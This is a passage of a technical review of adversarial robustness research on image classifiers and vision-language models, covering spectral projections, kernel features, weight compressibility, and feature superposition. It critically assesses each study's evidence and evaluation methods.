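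The theorem makes two assumptions. One is that the target equals w_c·h(x) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance at most σ², so the trained network is already correct apart from noise. The other is that some constant L limits how fast the representation can change: moving an input by a distance d never moves h(x) by more than Ld. The robustness of f is then at least

w_cᵀΣMw_c − εL‖M‖‖w_c‖√(σ² + w_cᵀΣw_c),

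where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches a vector. The first term is the agreement on clean data, and the second is a limit on how much an attack can subtract.

Now let M keep K eigenvectors of Σ and delete the rest. Such a projection has ‖M‖ = 1, so the second term is the same whichever eigenvectors it keeps. The first term is a sum with one contribution from each. For an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ, Σu = λu, and the contribution is

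w_cᵀΣu (u·w_c) = λ(w_c·u)².

Singh and colleagues rank directions by this score. It is high if representations are large or varied along u and the weights for class c also have a large component along u. The formula holds only for eigenvectors of Σ. The algorithm considers only these directions because searching all possible subspaces would need a separate eigendecomposition for every class.

### The algorithm

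1. Pass the training images through the network and compute Σ from their representations.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ.
3. For each class, score every eigenvector and select the K with the highest scores.
4. Combine the selections into one set, and let the columns of the matrix U be the eigenvectors in it.
5. Replace each class's weights w_c with UUᵀw_c, which removes their components along all other eigenvectors.

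The new weights have the same shape as the old ones, so classifying an image takes no longer than before. On a ResNet-50, the time per image was 0.370 milliseconds with the method and 0.369 without it.

Singh and colleagues usually set K to the number of classes. With K = 10 on CIFAR-10, the combined set has between 10 and 100 directions, depending on how much the classes' selections overlap. They justify this choice of K by neural collapse and by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues after the tenth. Under complete collapse, the readout weights would lie within the selected directions, so removing the others would change nothing. If the method changes accuracy, then the readout must still depend on directions outside the collapsed geometry.

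### What the score leaves out

Suppose a representation has a wide direction with eigenvalue 4 and a narrow one with eigenvalue 0.04, and a class has weights of 0.5 and 2 along them. The scores are 4 × 0.5² = 1.0 and 0.04 × 2² = 0.16, so the algorithm ranks the wide direction higher. But a shift of the same length changes the output four times as much along the narrow direction, and ten times as much relative to the output's natural spread in each direction. The score measures how much a direction contributes to the output on clean data, but not how far an attacker can move the output along that direction.

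The theorem loses this information by using one constant L for every direction. For Gaussian inputs with h(x) = x, Singh and colleagues also calculate the attack's effect exactly, and there the loss does depend on the direction. It is

ε√(2/π) ‖Mw_c‖ √(σ² + w_cᵀΣw_c).

With no noise, L = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the two formulas give different advice for the example:

| Directions kept | Clean agreement | Lower bound under attack | Exact value under attack |
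|---|---|---|---|
| Wide only | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Narrow only | 0.16 | −0.95 | −0.70 |
| Both | 1.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Deleting the narrow direction raises the exact robustness from 0.27 to 0.79, and it helps at any budget above about 0.12. The lower bound, however, is highest when both directions remain. In general, deleting an eigenvector never raises the bound, because it can only reduce the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The theorem ranks directions for a given K, but it does not justify deleting any of them.

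The paper also defines the information in a feature as its agreement with the target on clean data. For a set of eigenvectors, this equals the sum of their scores, so the directions scored as most robust are always the most informative. Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage because it limits the loss of clean accuracy. But it also means that the score cannot isolate the features central to the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, which are both highly predictive and easy to alter. Such directions get high scores and stay in the network.

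### Results on CIFAR-10

Singh and colleagues tested 18-layer ResNets with K = 10, using 40 steps of PGD at a max-norm budget of 8/255. They computed the attack separately for each network, before and after the change:

| Training | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% | 88.53% | 1.02% | 4.35% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 78.69% | 78.75% | 1.30% | 7.01% |
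| Adversarial, PGD | 83.53% | 83.22% | 42.20% | 43.29% |
| Adversarial, mixed with clean images | 91.86% | 91.26% | 44.76% | 46.95% |
| Adversarial, Carlini–Wagner loss | 85.16% | 84.91% | 40.12% | 42.33% |
| TRADES | 81.22% | 80.68% | 51.93% | 53.50% |

The standard network gained 3.3 points under attack and lost 6.75 points on clean images, so the deleted directions carried useful signal. The adversarially trained networks gained between 1.1 and 2.2 points under attack and lost less than one point on clean images. Under Euclidean attacks of length 0.5, the standard network's accuracy rose from 0.39% to 9.73%.

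These gains are small, even though the change removes at least 412 of the 512 directions from the readout. The standard network still misclassifies more than 95% of attacked images afterward, so an attacker can do nearly all the damage through the remaining directions.

A transfer test comes closer to showing which directions the original attack used. Singh and colleagues computed perturbations against the original network and tested the modified network on the perturbed images. The modified readout ignores any part of the representation shift along the deleted directions. With standard training, accuracy on these images rose from 1.02% for the original network to 10.36% for the modified one. The modified network classifies 88.53% of clean images correctly, so for at least 78% of test images the shift along the remaining directions was enough to cause an error. For the network trained on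 PGD examples, accuracy rose from 42.20% to 46.02%.

The paper has no control that removes the same number of random directions, or that keeps the weak directions and removes the strong ones. Without one, we can't tell whether the weak directions contribute disproportionately to the vulnerability. The projection's effect also depends on the layer. When Singh and colleagues applied it to an earlier layer of the PGD-trained network, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 42.20% to 36.06%.

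Having few directions does not by itself make a network robust. In a separate comparison, Singh and colleagues added another hidden layer and trained the networks adversarially. Accuracy under attack was 42.43% with 10 units in that layer and 42.73% with 512. Applying the projection to the larger network raised its accuracy under attack to 43.53%.

### How reliable the gains are

An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack may find more errors. Some differences between attacks in the paper are larger than the gains from the method. With a step size of one quarter of the budget, the original standard network scored 1.02% and the modified one scored 4.35%. With a step size of one twentieth, the scores were 0.03% and 9.73%.

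Perturbations computed against the modified PGD-trained network lowered the original network's accuracy to 34.80%, compared with 42.20% when the original was attacked directly. For the network trained with the Carlini–Wagner loss, accuracy was 3.92%, compared with about 40% under direct attack. This is surprising because perturbations made for one network would normally be expected to work less well on another. Singh and colleagues conclude that their method produces stronger adversarial examples. The result also means that direct attacks on the original networks missed many errors, so the "before" accuracies are too high. The true gain could be larger than reported, or a better attack could also break the modified networks.

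The tests with temperature scaling give more reason for doubt. This technique divides all class scores by the same constant to make a network's confidence more accurate, and it cannot change which class has the highest score. Singh and colleagues nevertheless report that it increased the gain from their method. Under direct attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy rose from 42.96% to 50.08%. On adversarial images made for the original network, however, the modified network's accuracy was only 41.38%, lower than the original's 42.96%. The other three adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern. The images made for the original did more damage than the direct attack, so the direct attack failed to find the worst case, and most of the seven-point gain is not real robustness. This is evidence against Singh and colleagues' claim that the tests rule out obfuscated gradients, which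 make an attack fail without making the network robust.

AutoAttack should be a more reliable test. Singh and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack changed by +1.19, +1.50, +1.22 and −0.02 percentage points for four published CIFAR-10 networks with K = 10. For four CIFAR-100 networks with K = 100, it rose by between 0.13 and 0.28 points, or at most 28 images in a test set of 10,000.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four component attacks, so the combined accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under any one of them. For the first CIFAR-10 network, the paper reports 60.72% under AutoAttack after the change but 60.21% under FAB alone. If the FAB figure is right, the gain over the original 59.53% is at most 0.68 points. The third network has the same problem before and after the change.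 The evidence supports a small benefit for some networks, but not the consistent improvement the paper claims.

### Kernel eigenvectors as features

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, had earlier found that robust features lie at the top of a different spectrum. They used the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to its parameters. The kernel is large if a training step on x′ would also change the output for x. For an extremely wide network that learns in very small steps, it stays constant during training. The output of the trained network is then a sum of features, one for each eigenvector v_i of the matrix of kernel values between training images:

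f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = [Θ(x, X)·v_i] (v_i·Y) / λ_i.

Here Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training images, Y lists their labels, and λ_i is the eigenvalue.

The kernel and the feature covariance coincide in the special case where only the readout learns, by least squares on a fixed representation. The kernel is then h(x)·h(x′), its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the uncentred Σ multiplied by the number of training images, and each feature reduces to (w·u_i)(u_i·h(x)). When all layers learn, the kernel also includes the gradients of earlier layers, so its leading features may not match the leading directions of the last hidden layer.

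Tsilivis and Kempe treated each feature as a separate classifier. They measured its usefulness as accuracy on new images and its robustness as accuracy under a one-step attack on that feature alone, whereas Singh and colleagues combined these two properties into one score. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images of cars and airplanes, features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. One responded to an image's dominant colour and another to horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the class but failed under attack, and their gradients looked like noise.

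Gradient descent follows the same order, fitting directions with large eigenvalues first. Singh and colleagues derive this for a readout on a fixed representation. After t steps of size η, the weight along u_i has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)ᵗ of its final value. With η = 0.1, ten steps bring the weight to 99% of its final value along a direction of eigenvalue 4, but only 4% along one of eigenvalue 0.04. Stopping early therefore has a similar effect to deleting weak directions.

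Singh and colleagues also offer a proof that robust kernel features are those with the largest eigenvalues. The proof shows that an attack can move a feature by at most an amount of order 1/λ_i, where λ_i is the feature's eigenvalue. This upper bound allows features with small eigenvalues to move far, but it does not show that they do.

Removing the non-robust kernel features did not reliably produce accurate, robust classifiers either. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by measured robustness and built classifiers from the top few. These were somewhat robust on cars and airplanes, but on ten-class MNIST no selection was both accurate and robust. They conclude that a standard network's robust features are probably not enough, and that some form of data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary, at least for the models they tested. When they trained a six-layer network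 adversarially on CIFAR-10, the kernel's eigenvectors rotated early in training, and its 20 largest eigenvalues became more dominant than under standard training.

These results apply most directly to very wide networks. Tsilivis and Kempe confirmed that perturbations computed from the kernel, without the trained weights, fooled wide two-layer networks about as well as direct attacks. They visualised features only for fairly simple architectures. A constant kernel also does not describe how the networks that Singh and colleagues modified learn their representations.

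### Weak directions of the weight matrices

In vision-language models, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that the bottom of the spectrum is vulnerable, but they studied the spectrum of the weight matrices rather than the feature covariance. The bottom of that spectrum consists of the right singular vectors with the smallest singular values, which are the input directions that a matrix maps almost to zero. The researchers measured the share of a representation's squared length that lies along the bottom ten or the top ten right singular vectors.

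The first test used an attack that only pushes internal representations away from the clean ones and has no spectral goal. Across 100 images, the share along the bottom vectors rose at two types of feed-forward layer, while the share along the top vectors stayed the same or fell. Attention layers did not show this pattern.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then built an attack that steers representations towards the bottom vectors on purpose. They scored it by ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between a model's descriptions of the clean and the attacked image. Lower values mean a stronger attack. At a max-norm budget of 0.005, the results were:

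| Model | Best other attack | Attack towards bottom vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.291 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.228 | 0.221 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, steering towards the top vectors instead caused only minor damage. This comparison is a control that the projection experiments lack, but it covers only one model.

The explanation for the differences between models is less convincing. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the attack's large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to that model having the most near-cancelled directions. But they found a smallest singular value below 0.001 in 24.9% of the matrices examined in Qwen2.5-VL and in 27.7% of those in LLaVA-1.5, where the attack gained far less. These percentages also don't show how many near-cancelled directions each matrix has, because they count every matrix with at least one.

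The finding is compatible with the top-of-spectrum results because the two kinds of weak direction can do harm in opposite ways. A narrow direction of the feature covariance is harmful if the readout amplifies it, as in the example with weights of 0.5 and 2. A direction that the next matrix cancels has almost no effect of its own, but moving a representation towards it can still do harm if the representation's length stays about the same, because this leaves less of that length along the directions that carry the image's content forward. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also measured the share along the bottom vectors for clean representations, but did not compare these vectors with the eigenvectors of a feature covariance.

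## Networks compressed into fewer directions

Singh and colleagues deleted weak directions from a trained network, which improved robustness only slightly. Making a network rely on fewer directions during training has a larger effect, but it reduces robustness. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that networks concentrated in this way became easier to attack. They studied the rows and singular values of the weight matrices, not a feature covariance.

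### Spectral and neuron compressibility

Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of a hidden layer's weight matrix W. If we keep only the k largest, the relative error is

e = (σ_{k+1} + σ_{k+2} + …) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

The layer is spectrally compressible if e is small for a small k, meaning W is close to a low-rank matrix. Neuron compressibility uses the same formula but replaces the singular values with the sum of absolute weights in each row of W. A layer with this property can lose whole units with little effect. Both are forms of structured compressibility, because compression removes entire directions or units rather than scattered individual weights.

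A second number, the spread b, describes how unequal the k largest values are: σ_k = (1 − b)σ₁. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes neither e nor b, so Barsbey and colleagues measure the size of the weights separately, by the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a layer with n singular values, they prove that

√((1 − ne²)/k) · ‖W‖_F ≤ σ₁ ≤ ((1 − e)/(1 − b)) · (√n/k) · ‖W‖_F.

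The largest singular value is the most that the layer can stretch a perturbation in the Euclidean norm. The three invented matrices below all have a Frobenius norm of 10, and k is 2:

| Singular values | e | b | Lower bound | σ₁ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 6.8 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 9.85, 1, 1, 1 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 6.7 | 9.85 | 83 |

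The paper's main text gives only the upper bound on σ₁, which cannot show that concentration makes a layer more sensitive. In the last row, this bound is eight times ‖W‖_F, although σ₁ can never exceed ‖W‖_F. The appendix gives the lower bound, which shows that σ₁ must rise when a few directions hold nearly all of a fixed total.

Neuron compressibility has similar bounds for the max norm, where a layer can stretch a perturbation by at most its largest row sum of absolute values. Sparsity within a row helps by lowering this sum for a given Euclidean length. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, but their sums are 1 and 2. In line with this, Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from neuron compressibility under max-norm attacks, but not the harm from spectral compressibility under Euclidean attacks.

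### How an attack uses a strong direction

Each singular value σ_i comes with an input direction v_i and an output direction u_i. An attack can exploit a large σ₁ as follows:

1. The layer measures how much of the pattern v_i its input contains, multiplies the result by σ_i and passes it on along u_i.
2. A perturbation δ therefore changes the output by Wδ = σ₁(v₁·δ)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·δ)u₂ + …
3. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the attacker does best to choose δ = 0.5v₁, which changes the output by 0.5σ₁. That is 2.5 for the first matrix in the table and 4.9 for the third.
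4. The clean image's contribution, Wx, stays the same, so the larger change makes up more of the attacked representation.
5. The next layer has to respond to u₁. If it cancels that direction, the perturbation disappears.

To account for the last step, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds together and correct the product with alignment factors of at most 1, which measure how well the strong directions of consecutive layers match. If L is the resulting limit on how much the hidden layers can stretch a perturbation, and c is the vector of readout weights in a two-class problem, then

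average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + εL‖c‖₂.

They tested this on networks with two hidden layers that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, varying the rank of the layers. The bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

A large σ₁ is not always harmful. If the classes differ along v₁, the layer amplifies that difference as much as it amplifies the attack. The length of the representation shift divided by the length of the clean representation is more informative than σ₁. Barsbey and colleagues found that this ratio grew as they made a one-layer MNIST network more compressible while holding ‖W‖_F fixed.

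### Alignment with singular directions

To see which directions an attack uses, Barsbey and colleagues computed

ρ_i = v_i·δ / ‖δ‖₂,

the cosine between the perturbation and each input direction. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks with one hidden layer of 400 units. One had no penalty, and the other had a penalty on the sum of its singular values, which leaves a few large ones. Over 100 images, attacks on the first network used all of the 20 strongest directions, while attacks on the second concentrated on a few. The representation also moved further, relative to its clean length, in the second network.

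In an example with a single image, PGD was mostly using v₁ by its sixth step. NES, an attack that uses only the class scores and estimates the gradient from random changes to the image, also ended up using the strong directions after about 200 steps.

Some of this alignment follows from arithmetic. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to the image is

σ₁(u₁·g)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·g)v₂ + …,

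where g is the gradient at the layer's output. If g has equal components along all the u_i, the first two directions hold 50% of the gradient's squared length for singular values (5, 5, 5, 5) and 98% for (7, 7, 1, 1). Any attack that follows the gradient will then align with the strong directions, whether or not compression has made the network less robust. Alignment shows the route an attack takes, and we need the accuracy under attack to know how much damage it does.

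Universal perturbations provide a better test of the mechanism. The strong directions belong to the network rather than to any one image, so a single perturbation along them should make the network misclassify many images. Barsbey and colleagues found that greater neuron compressibility made networks more vulnerable to both universal and ordinary perturbations. Enlarging all the weights without concentrating them increased vulnerability only to ordinary perturbations.

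### Accuracy as compression increases

The experiments covered fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The main attack was AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. For networks with standard training, the attack budgets were 2/255 in the max norm and 0.125 in the Euclidean norm, a quarter of the usual values, because larger attacks reduced accuracy too close to zero for comparison.

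The paper gives exact figures for two pretrained transformers, a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN. A penalty of strength α pushed both towards neuron compressibility:

| α | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
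| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are the clearest, because clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points while accuracy under attack fell by 30. The ViT also became worse at classifying clean images, which accounts for part of its drop in accuracy under attack. Weak penalties made little difference to either network.

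An 18-layer ResNet and a WideResNet at first became slightly more robust as neuron compressibility rose, but a VGG did not. The standard penalty also shrinks the weights overall, and at low strength the benefit of smaller weights outweighed the harm from concentration. Barsbey and colleagues therefore fixed the Frobenius norm in their fully connected networks and used a penalty that does not depend on the weights' scale in the ResNet.

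The vulnerability carried over to a new task. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with a compression penalty remained easier to attack after its hidden layers were frozen and a new readout was trained on CIFAR-10. Penalising the alignment between consecutive layers, another quantity in the bound, made compressible networks more robust, as expected.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a comparison of existing networks, but a compression penalty may also change which features a network learns. If a network with fewer directions kept the most predictive features and these were non-robust, that would also lower its accuracy under attack. The experiments did not measure the robustness of individual features.

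### Compression under adversarial training

Adversarial training raised robustness at every level of compression, but the more compressible networks were still less robust, and by a similar proportion. Barsbey and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples and tested the networks at the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5.

This makes it hard to get a network that is both small and robust. Before pruning, an adversarially trained ResNet was more accurate and more robust without the compression penalty than with it. As the researchers removed more filters, the network trained without the penalty lost accuracy and robustness much faster than the one trained with it. However, the network trained with the penalty never matched the unpruned network trained without it.

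### Low-rank weights and low-variance features

Low-rank weights are easy to confuse with low-variance features. Suppose a linear layer has singular values σ_i, with input directions v_i and output directions u_i, and its inputs vary independently along each v_i with variance λ_i. The features then have variance σ_i²λ_i along u_i, while an attacker with budget ε can move them by up to εσ_i. A collapsed feature direction is therefore hard to move if σ_i is small, but not if its variance is low only because λ_i is small.

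Compression collapses directions by shrinking σ_i. Where it reduces a singular value to zero, the layer's output has no variance along u_i, and no perturbation of the layer's input can move it in that direction. The attacks in these experiments used the strong directions that remained. The attacks of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues instead moved representations into directions that the next weight matrix almost discards. The rank of a perturbation as a grid of pixels is a separate property.

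### Earlier studies that seem to disagree

In 2017, a study linked robustness to using more dimensions. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept every singular value of the hidden layers' weights close to 1. After each ordinary training step, they applied the update

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

which changes each singular value s by β(s − s³). Values between 0 and 1 grow and values above 1 shrink. Wide residual networks trained this way, with a matching limit on how layers combine their inputs, were more accurate under a one-step attack. When the perturbation was 1% as long as the image, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100. One-step attacks miss many errors, so these figures say little about resistance to PGD.

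Cisse and colleagues also counted the dimensions needed to hold 99% of the total, uncentred covariance of the activations. They did this in fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 units per layer:

| Layer | Standard | Adversarial | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 56.0% |

The Parseval network used far more dimensions than the standard one and was more robust. But the adversarially trained network was about as robust as the Parseval network and used only about 8 dimensions in the last layer, compared with about 1,150 for the Parseval network. The number of dimensions alone therefore cannot explain why both are robust.

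Three years later, a study found the opposite sign. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, varied how strongly individual units prefer one class. A unit's selectivity is

(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activation for its favourite class and r its average for the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. By rewarding or penalising selectivity during training, they produced residual networks with different levels of it on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

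Networks with higher class selectivity were more robust to one-step attacks and PGD, but less robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. Fewer principal components also explained 95% of the variance of their clean activations in the early layers. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), a shorter first version of this work, suggested that high-dimensional representations may cause adversarial vulnerability. However, the PGD attack may have been weak, because its step size was only 0.0001. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, it would need more than 600 steps to use its whole budget of 16/255.

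The signs differ because dimension and sensitivity can change independently. The next invented example assumes inputs with a variance of 1 in every direction:

| Singular values | Participation ratio of features | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.00 | 5 |
| 9.85, 1, 1, 1 | 1.06 | 9.85 |
| 2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 | 1 |

Compressing a network at a fixed Frobenius norm resembles moving from the first row to the second, with fewer dimensions and more stretch. Parseval training resembles moving from the second row to the fourth, with more dimensions and less stretch. Raising selectivity resembles moving from the first row to the third. Leavitt and Morcos found that more selective networks had a smaller Jacobian from image to class scores, so these networks had fewer early dimensions and were also less sensitive.

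In all three cases, robustness rose when sensitivity fell, whether the number of dimensions went up or down. Sensitivity therefore explains the results better than dimension does. But none of the studies held sensitivity fixed while changing the number of dimensions, so dimension may still have a smaller effect of its own.

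## Features that share directions: superposition

A compressed network has fewer directions available but may still need to represent many features, which then have to share directions. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. For example, an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from a representation of 512 numbers.

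### How overlapping features interfere

Suppose a representation is a sum of features, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where a_i is the strength of feature i and the unit vector v_i is its direction. A linear reading of feature j gives

v_j·h = a_j + the sum of a_i(v_i·v_j) over all other features i.

The second part is interference, which is zero only if the other active features are at right angles to v_j or cancel each other out.

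Three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two directions is −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 raises its own reading by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5. If only that feature is active, the network can remove the false readings by setting negative values to zero. If two features are active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.5. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

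An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary data rarely contain. Suppose three features, each with its own input value, have directions spread evenly over two dimensions. With a Euclidean budget of ε, the attacker can raise the first feature's reading by 1.22ε by increasing its input and decreasing the other two. If the features did not overlap, the reading could rise by only ε. In general, spreading k directions evenly over m dimensions multiplies the maximum increase by √(k/m), which is about 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

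### When interference changes the predicted class

More sensitive readings do not always lead to errors. When three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, the difference between any two readings is 1.5 times the difference between the corresponding features, so the strongest feature has the highest reading whatever the attacker does. Neural collapse arranges C classes in C − 1 dimensions in the same regular way, so this kind of overlap does not by itself make a classifier choose the wrong class.

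Four classes in a plane are different. Let their directions point right, up, left and down, and let the correct class be the one with the largest input value. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Attacked | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

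The attack has a Euclidean length of 0.12. Class 1 still has the largest input value, but the network now predicts class 2, because the attacker also changed the evidence for two unrelated classes. With four dimensions, each class could have its own direction, and an attack could change the prediction only by changing the correct answer too.

### Attacks on a toy classifier

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a larger version of this problem. Each input has k groups of values between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. One linear map W_e compresses the input to m numbers, and another turns them into k scores. After each attack, the researchers recalculated the correct class and counted the attack as successful only if the prediction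 had changed and the correct class had not.

For a Euclidean budget, the perturbation that most increases the score of class t relative to class s is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where w_t and w_s are the readout weights of the two classes. This is the earlier rule for carrying a feature direction back to the input. In the trained networks, the input directions of each class nearly match its readout weights, so the formula gives the change to each input value in terms of the overlaps between classes.

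The perturbations that PGD found were close to this prediction, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions. However, this is weak evidence that superposition causes the errors, because in a linear network the gradient points in nearly the predicted direction once one wrong class dominates. An independent replication in 2026 obtained cosines of 1.00 in all three cases by letting PGD continue after the network's predicted class first changed. The perturbations matched the predicted direction even in networks without superposition, where the attacks failed.

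The comparison with those networks is better evidence. When m equalled k, the classes had perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested. They also measured accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.2 while increasing the number of classes per dimension. The replication found the same downward trend, though many of its figures differed:

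| Classes per dimension | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and its authors attribute the higher accuracy at m = 2 to the longer training. Its attack also used random starting points and five restarts, which the original paper describes but the paper's released code omits. This difference in the attack probably explains the lower accuracy at m = 5 with more than one class per dimension. The original figures suggest that when classes overlap, a wider layer is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension, but in the replication this is clear only at four classes per dimension.

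These tests did not include the case of m + 1 classes, where a regular arrangement would cause no errors. The results show that crowding led to vulnerability in the arrangements the networks learned, but other forms of superposition may not have this effect. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

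### Transfer between networks with similar geometry

Rotating all the directions in a representation together preserves their overlaps. If two networks differ only by such a rotation, applied to both the input directions and the readout weights, the formula gives the same perturbation for both. Stevinson and colleagues used this to explain why attacks transfer between separately trained networks.

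The researchers varied which features tended to occur together in the training data. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When features occurred independently, the networks arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

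In the replication, transfer again increased with geometric similarity, though the rates differed for paired and ring-shaped data. Both studies changed the training data along with the geometry, but the low transfer rate for independent features shows that learning the same task from the same kind of data is not enough for attacks to transfer.

### Tests on image classifiers

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer of m units before the readout of a vision transformer. They used the overlaps between the readout weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of all the other classes. They then compared this prediction with the changes implied by the actual perturbation and the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of 2/255, the results were:

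| Width m | Mean absolute cosine between classes | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation also fell as width increased in a ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33, and in an MLP-Mixer, an architecture without convolutions or attention, from 0.70 to 0.15. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100.

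A high correlation is less surprising in two dimensions. To first order, the perturbation changes each class score by w_c·Δh, while the prediction is w_c·(w_t − w_s), so any shift that favours the target class over the original one tends to correlate with the prediction. For ten classes spaced evenly around a plane, choosing at random among the shift directions that favour the target would give an average correlation of about 0.64. The table's mean absolute cosine of 0.61 matches this even spacing. The transformer's correlation of 0.89 is well above the 0.64 baseline, but the MLP-Mixer's 0.70 is only slightly higher.

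At width 10, the classes no longer need to share directions. The mean absolute cosine is 0.12, close to the 0.11 of neural collapse, where the predicted changes for other classes would all be zero. This leaves little pattern for the correlation to measure.

The accuracies count more strongly against a strong version of the superposition account. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 units removed most of the overlap between classes, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. The narrowest network kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (20%) than the widest did (15%). Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly constant accuracy under attack as evidence that reduced capacity does not cause the vulnerability. By the same reasoning, overlap at the readout is not its main cause in these networks. Features could still overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did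 not change.

They also removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This links the structure of attacks to collapse in the total covariance of the representation. Ten collapsed and regularly arranged classes would require nine components, so a count of six means the classes vary more along some directions than others. But the correlation describes which scores an attack changes, not how often it succeeds, so the experiment does not show that this collapse made the networks less robust.

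### What adversarial training does to superposition

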